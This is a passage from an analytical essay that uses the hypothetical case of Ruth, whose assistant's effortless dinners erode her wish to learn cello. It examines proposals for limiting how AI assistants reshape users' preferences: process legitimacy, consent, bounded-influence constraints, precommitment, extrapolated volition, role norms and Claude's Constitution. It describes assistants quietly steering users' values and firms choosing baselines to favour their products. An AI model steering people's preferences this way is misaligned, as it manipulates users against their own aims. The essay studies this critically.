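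In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something in it and listens for weeks until he hears what it is. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a recommender system offers and is soon going to jazz concerts. Since they all end up loving jazz, any difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Ammann looks at how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel does well on both counts, Elsa does badly, and Finley, who never set out to like jazz, is somewhere in between.

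Ruth is like Daniel if she practises to hear more in the cello suites, but more like Finley if she drifts into comfort. She can refuse dinner any evening, but she has no reason to until she notices what is happening, and by then she may not want to. Ammann's account fits this case well because it allows for degrees of legitimacy, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should order dinner tonight.

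One could also require that the person be aware of the influence. Ashton and Franklin doubt that this is enough, because people can be manipulated even when they know about the manipulation and how it works. Telling Ruth what the dinners do to her would therefore not make them harmless. Franklin and colleagues discuss a stricter test from Cass Sunstein, on which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The dinners would count as manipulative on this test, but it is too broad, because a comfortable chair would count too.

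Franklin and colleagues also discuss "sludge", which includes obstacles that make it harder for people to do what is in their interest. Ruth can arrange dinner with one sentence, but to practise she has to get out the cello, tune it and find the right page. The assistant didn't create these obstacles, but it has removed the ones to dinner. It could make practice easier too by putting the music on the stand before she gets home. Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to prefer activities they find easier, so this might help her wish last without any persuasion.

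*Who's in Charge?* offers a more practical test in its instructions to the AI models that classified conversations with Claude. Under these instructions, a change of values counts as genuine learning if the person reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values. This test distinguishes Omar from Ruth, who never considered the matter, but the contented Ruth could also pass if someone asked her to reflect.

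*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements on it should be, including disclosure, a way to contest the influence, and reversibility. Reversibility is useful if someone checks for it early, say by switching the assistant off for a week every month or two while Ruth's wish is still strong. But a strict rule requiring it would forbid too much. Parents can't go back to being people who never had a child, and Ruth might not be able to stop hearing what she had learned to hear in Bach.

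### How an assistant can hold someone back

Freezing can happen even when an assistant does nothing underhand. In the mathematical model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values. At each step it closes a fraction λ of the gap between that estimate and her actual values. Its influence pulls her back towards the estimate with strength α, while her own experience pulls her towards values that suit her circumstances with strength w. If those circumstances change at a steady speed v, she ends up trailing behind them by a distance of

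(α + λ) / (λw) × v.

With the model's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she is behind by 40 steps' worth of change. Without the assistant's influence, she would still be 20 steps behind, because learning takes time. If the assistant updated its estimate five times as fast, the lag would fall from 40 steps to 24.

So an assistant that keeps up with its user's changing values holds her back less. But the model assumes that the values her circumstances draw her towards are the ones that serve her best, and Ruth's circumstances may be drawing her towards the armchair. An assistant that updated quickly would go along with that. One with an outdated idea of Ruth would keep mentioning the cello, but an assistant that was as slow to update would annoy Omar for years.

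Measurement can also narrow what people care about. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures such as exam grades focus people's attention on what the measures capture. If Ruth's assistant logged her practice in minutes, she might start to care about the minutes and stop noticing whether she heard more in the suites. Her desire to learn could then turn into a desire for a higher number, and the log would not show the change.

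### Five limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and propose limits on how they may do it. The system tries to improve its user's estimated well-being, using only policies that respect five constraints. In the formulas, τ is the course of events up to time T, θₜ is the state of the person's preferences at time t, and sₜ is the person's situation and beliefs at that time. Each ε is a tolerance that someone has to choose, and γ can give less weight to conflicts further in the future.

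| Constraint | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much over time | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she doesn't much wish things had gone differently | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t |
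| Epistemic integrity | Factual beliefs that shape her preferences don't become less accurate on average | Expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | No single formula |

Reflective endorsement would not rule out either of Ruth's paths, though it looks like the natural safeguard for her. D_refl measures how far she would prefer some readily available alternative to what actually happened, judged by her final preferences. On the scores used earlier for coaching and comfort, contented Ruth ranks constant comfort first and eager Ruth ranks constant coaching first. D_refl is therefore zero on both paths, so both pass even with zero tolerance.

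A mixture could fail, however. If Ruth practised all winter and then slid into comfort, she might look back on the scales as a waste of time. The constraint can therefore favour a complete change over a partial one. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. If that period included the first month, comfort would fail, because Ruth was still eager then and would object. But a later decision to give up the cello and write music might also fail, if Ruth would have hated the idea in the first month.

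Bounded influence depends on a comparison with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here E_π[θₜ] is the expected state of her preferences at time t if the system follows policy π, and d measures distance. The budget B limits the total gap over time, and δ_max limits the gap at any one time. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open, but it might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

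The choice can affect the result. Suppose again that the strength of Ruth's wish starts at 0.60, rises by 0.02 with each day of coaching and falls by 0.02 with each day of comfort. The budget is 1.5 over ten days, and δ_max is too large to matter.

| What would happen under the baseline | Her wish on day ten | Budget that comfort uses | Budget that coaching uses | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth stays as she is | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Both |
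| Ruth loses interest by herself | 0.40 | 0 | 2.20 | Comfort only |
| A human tutor keeps her practising | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0 | Coaching only |

Anyone who wants the assistant to coach Ruth can get that result by choosing the tutor as the baseline, and a company that sells dinners can choose a baseline in which she loses interest. If the baseline is Ruth as she is now, the formula treats losing the wish the same as strengthening it, because it measures only how far she changes, not in which direction.

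The formula has other gaps. It compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to leave Ruth obsessed (1.00) or nearly indifferent (0.20) would average 0.60 and use none of the budget. It also counts a lasting change again every day. If the assistant made her wish 0.05 stronger than it would otherwise have been, the budget of 1.5 would run out after thirty days, and the assistant would then have to undo its help or break the constraint. A fixed budget over a long enough period therefore forbids almost any lasting influence, including a good teacher's.

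Inner coherence could even count against practice. Kanwal and Tran want systems to help people bring their everyday goals into line with their deeper commitments, but the formula measures only how much the two conflict, regardless of which one changes to resolve it. Suppose comfort takes thirty evenings to end Ruth's wish, and her conflict scores 1 on each of those evenings and 0 afterwards. Over three hundred evenings, her total is 30. If coaching instead leaves her slightly torn every evening, scoring 0.2 each time, her total is 60, so a tolerance of 40 would allow comfort but not coaching.

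Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from falsely telling Ruth that she has no ear for music. But it applies only to factual errors, and dinner doesn't give her any false beliefs.

Empowerment under uncertainty helps Lena the most of the five. An assistant that wasn't sure what she might come to value would have a reason to keep her options open, perhaps by taking her to a concert or letting her try an instrument. But that reason weakens as the assistant becomes more confident about what she will value. Someone who has wanted the same comfortable evening for twenty years is very easy to predict, so she would get the least help of this kind.

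Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their constraints are the only correct ones. They say that once a model lets preferences change, people still have to decide which changes count as improvements. They also concede that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without it is a poor guide when someone's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. Their framework makes these decisions explicit, which is an advantage over an assistant whose developers made them without noticing.

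### Asking her before she changes

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems ask for consent. A system that understood how an item would change a user's preferences could ask whether she was comfortable with that change before showing her the item. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content but not its effect on them.

Consent suits Ruth better than a rule against influence, because it lets her accept some changes and refuse others. If Omar's friends persuaded her that striving was vain, she might accept that change.

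It is hard to know what to ask about. One dinner makes almost no difference, so a warning before each one would be silly, and Ruth would soon stop reading it. The assistant would have to describe the whole pattern, perhaps by saying that if the next six months go like the last one, she will probably care less about learning. Nobody can yet make that forecast confidently. The wording of the question matters too. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to form them, including experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. Ruth could give different answers on the same evening to "Would you like to stop pushing yourself?" and "Would you mind losing interest in learning?"

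A simpler suggestion from Ashton and Franklin may be more useful. The system could tell people what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it. Someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could say they weren't really her taste, and the system would treat those viewings as an anomaly. This could have helped Ruth after her six days ill in bed. If the assistant had told her, "I now think you'd rather rest than learn," she could have replied that she had only been ill.

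That works while she still disagrees with the description. After a year of comfort, she would read it and say it was right.

### Binding the assistant in advance

Ruth could avoid depending on her later answers by giving the assistant instructions in her first year. Suppose she tells it to coach her on five evenings a week and not to order dinner on those evenings until she has practised, whatever she says at the time. At the invented rates, her wish would grow by 0.06 a week until it reached its maximum. If all went well, she would never become contented enough to want to cancel the instructions.

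But something may go wrong, and then someone has to decide when Ruth may cancel. If she can cancel at once, one tired evening could end the arrangement, but if she never can, the assistant will still be coaching her in old age because of something she said at thirty. Ulysses's sailors knew they could untie him once the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens, whereas Ruth's dinners will be just as tempting next year, so her arrangement has no obvious end point.

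A delay is the obvious compromise, and even a short one can protect her from an accident. Suppose she asks to cancel after her illness, when her wish is at 0.48, but the order stays in force for another two weeks. One evening of coaching would bring her wish back to 0.50, and she would probably withdraw the request before the two weeks ended.

The same delay would be unfair to Omar. He asks to stop after two years of thought, and the assistant spends the next two weeks making him ambitious again. This would be like a child choosing to ask the parent who it knows will say yes. The assistant could instead stop both the coaching and the dinners during the delay, so that it didn't influence the decision either way. That would be fairer, but if Ruth doesn't change when left alone, she will still be at 0.48 two weeks later and may well cancel.

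Ruth could make cancellation depend on her reasons as well as on time. She might have to explain the decision to her sister on a morning when she wasn't tired. Omar could do this easily. The contented Ruth might say truthfully that she had got used to comfort and liked it, and her sister would have to decide whether that was good enough. Ruth could rule out that reason in writing beforehand, but the later Ruth could object that she no longer accepts the standard.

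No rule for cancelling can satisfy both of them, but an expiry date can limit the damage. If the order lapsed after two years unless she renewed it, she would have time to find out what she could hear in the suites after serious practice. A mistaken commitment would take up two years of evenings rather than a lifetime of them. That seems a reasonable amount of authority to give a person over her near future. The order wouldn't protect her after the two years, but by then she would be choosing with experience of playing.

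### What she would want if she were more the person she wished to be

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that works out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were "more the people we wished we were". The AI acts where those wishes converge, and it extrapolates them in the way people would want.

The clause about the people we wished we were makes the wish to grow central. If the AI starts from Ruth in her first year, it imagines a Ruth who has overcome her tiredness and loves learning, and works out what she would want. This avoids freezing Ruth's desires, since the imagined Ruth can want things the present Ruth has never considered. The AI can also do this without altering the present Ruth, although acting on the answer may change her.

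But the clause depends on what she wishes to be when the AI begins. The contented Ruth wishes to stay much as she is, perhaps a little calmer, and extrapolating from her would make her more like that. Knowing more might lead her back to music, if someone could convey what there is to hear in the suites. But if she can appreciate it only after years of practice, as Callard's account of aspiration suggests, the AI would have to imagine her practising, and somebody would have to justify including those years rather than years spent on something else.

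Yudkowsky's AI would act for everyone, not for one household. People disagree about whether a quiet life is a good one, so their wishes might never converge on how Ruth should spend her evenings, and the AI might leave that to her. The date it started from would still matter for humanity as a whole, because if most people had already lost the wish to grow, the AI would be starting from a population that didn't wish to be different. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

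### The job of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their roles instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. A general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant by standards that the people affected had agreed on. They argue that some training already works this way. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they usually apply a standard rather than report what they would enjoy.

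They suggest that a good assistant stays aware that it may have misunderstood a person's values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. It also lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice "or even drift", without manipulating or restricting her.

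This could help Ruth because the assistant's standards needn't weaken when her wish does. After an illness, a good tutor would ask her whether she was ready to start again, even if she wasn't longing to play.

However, Ruth's assistant has more than one role. Good teachers don't excuse their pupils from scales every evening, while good waiters bring what people order. Ruth could reasonably expect either kind of service on a given evening, and the standards for each role don't determine which one the assistant should take. The allowance for drift also covers much of what the objection describes, so an assistant could meet these standards even as Ruth's wish disappeared.

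Any protection for learning would rest, as a list of objective goods does, on other people's judgement that learning is valuable rather than on Ruth's wish. That judgement can also change. A generation that grew up like Lena might decide that an assistant which kept mentioning the cello was rude.

### "Would endorse on reflection"

Anthropic has already written standards of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, and is used in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest, and acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who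 asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

Askell and colleagues say that the situation is different if the person has said she wants to improve her abilities. That describes Ruth in her first year almost exactly. An assistant that followed this guidance would have a reason to help her practise even when she mostly asked for recordings.

The phrase about reflection becomes ambiguous once Ruth has changed, because the passage doesn't specify whether it refers to her before or after the influence. Her reliance on the assistant is unacceptable on the first reading, since she would have been dismayed to learn where it was leading, but acceptable on the second, since she has thought about her evenings and likes them. Both readings give the same answer in the coding example, because getting a piece of code is unlikely to change what someone thinks about learning to program.

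The exception for people who want to improve applies if someone "has expressed" that desire, so it may favour the earlier Ruth. Read literally, it could still cover something she said in her first year when she is in her tenth, if the assistant had a record of it. But it would be odd to treat Omar's old ambitions that way after he had explained why he gave them up. A more sensible reading is that an earlier wish counts until the person has reconsidered it, and that silence alone is not reconsideration. On that reading, the assistant should at least ask Ruth about the cello before assuming she has finished with it.

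Askell and colleagues also give Claude reason to discourage dependence when it can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in someone's interest. Here Claude may draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in a person's life. They count supporting someone's growth as a sign of real care, and moralising as disrespectful. So their guidance rests partly on the user's preferences and partly on a view that growth is usually good for people, balanced against people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

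That balance leaves much to Claude's judgement, and Askell and colleagues warn that its behaviour may not always match their intentions. Other companies also build products on Claude and can restrict what it does in them. A firm selling an evening-meal service could, for ordinary business reasons, limit its assistant to meals, and Ruth's assistant would then never mention music.

### Comparing and combining the proposals

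| Proposal | Whose judgement decides | What change it allows | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the process | Whoever sets the standard for a good process | Change that the person directs and can stop | Slow change that she could stop but doesn't notice |
| *Constructive Alignment* | The person at the end, and whoever sets the baseline and limits | Change that she endorses and that stays near the baseline | Comfort and coaching can both pass |
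| Asking first | The person when the system asks | Change that she agrees to | Forecasts are poor, and her reasons for agreeing may change |
| Precommitment | The person when she gives the order | Whatever her order leaves open | When she may cancel |
| Extrapolated volition | An idealised version of the person, or of humanity | Change that this version would want | The result depends on when the extrapolation starts |
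| Role-based norms | The people who agree on the norms | Exploration, reflection, choice and drift, but not manipulation | Which role applies, and what happens when the norms change |

Some of these methods would work better together. In her first year, Ruth could write down which changes in herself she would welcome and which she would want to hear about. The assistant could regularly show her this note along with its current estimate of what she wants. If she asked it to stop coaching her, it could suspend the coaching and the dinners for two weeks before acting on the request. The arrangement could lapse after two years unless she renewed it.

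The timing of the checks would matter. At the invented rate of 0.02 a day, comfort would reduce Ruth's wish from 0.60 to zero in thirty days, so if checks were three months apart, the first would come two months too late. Real changes are probably much slower. The arrangement doesn't assume that growth is the right choice, so Omar could also use it to make sure his assistant didn't draw him back into striving.
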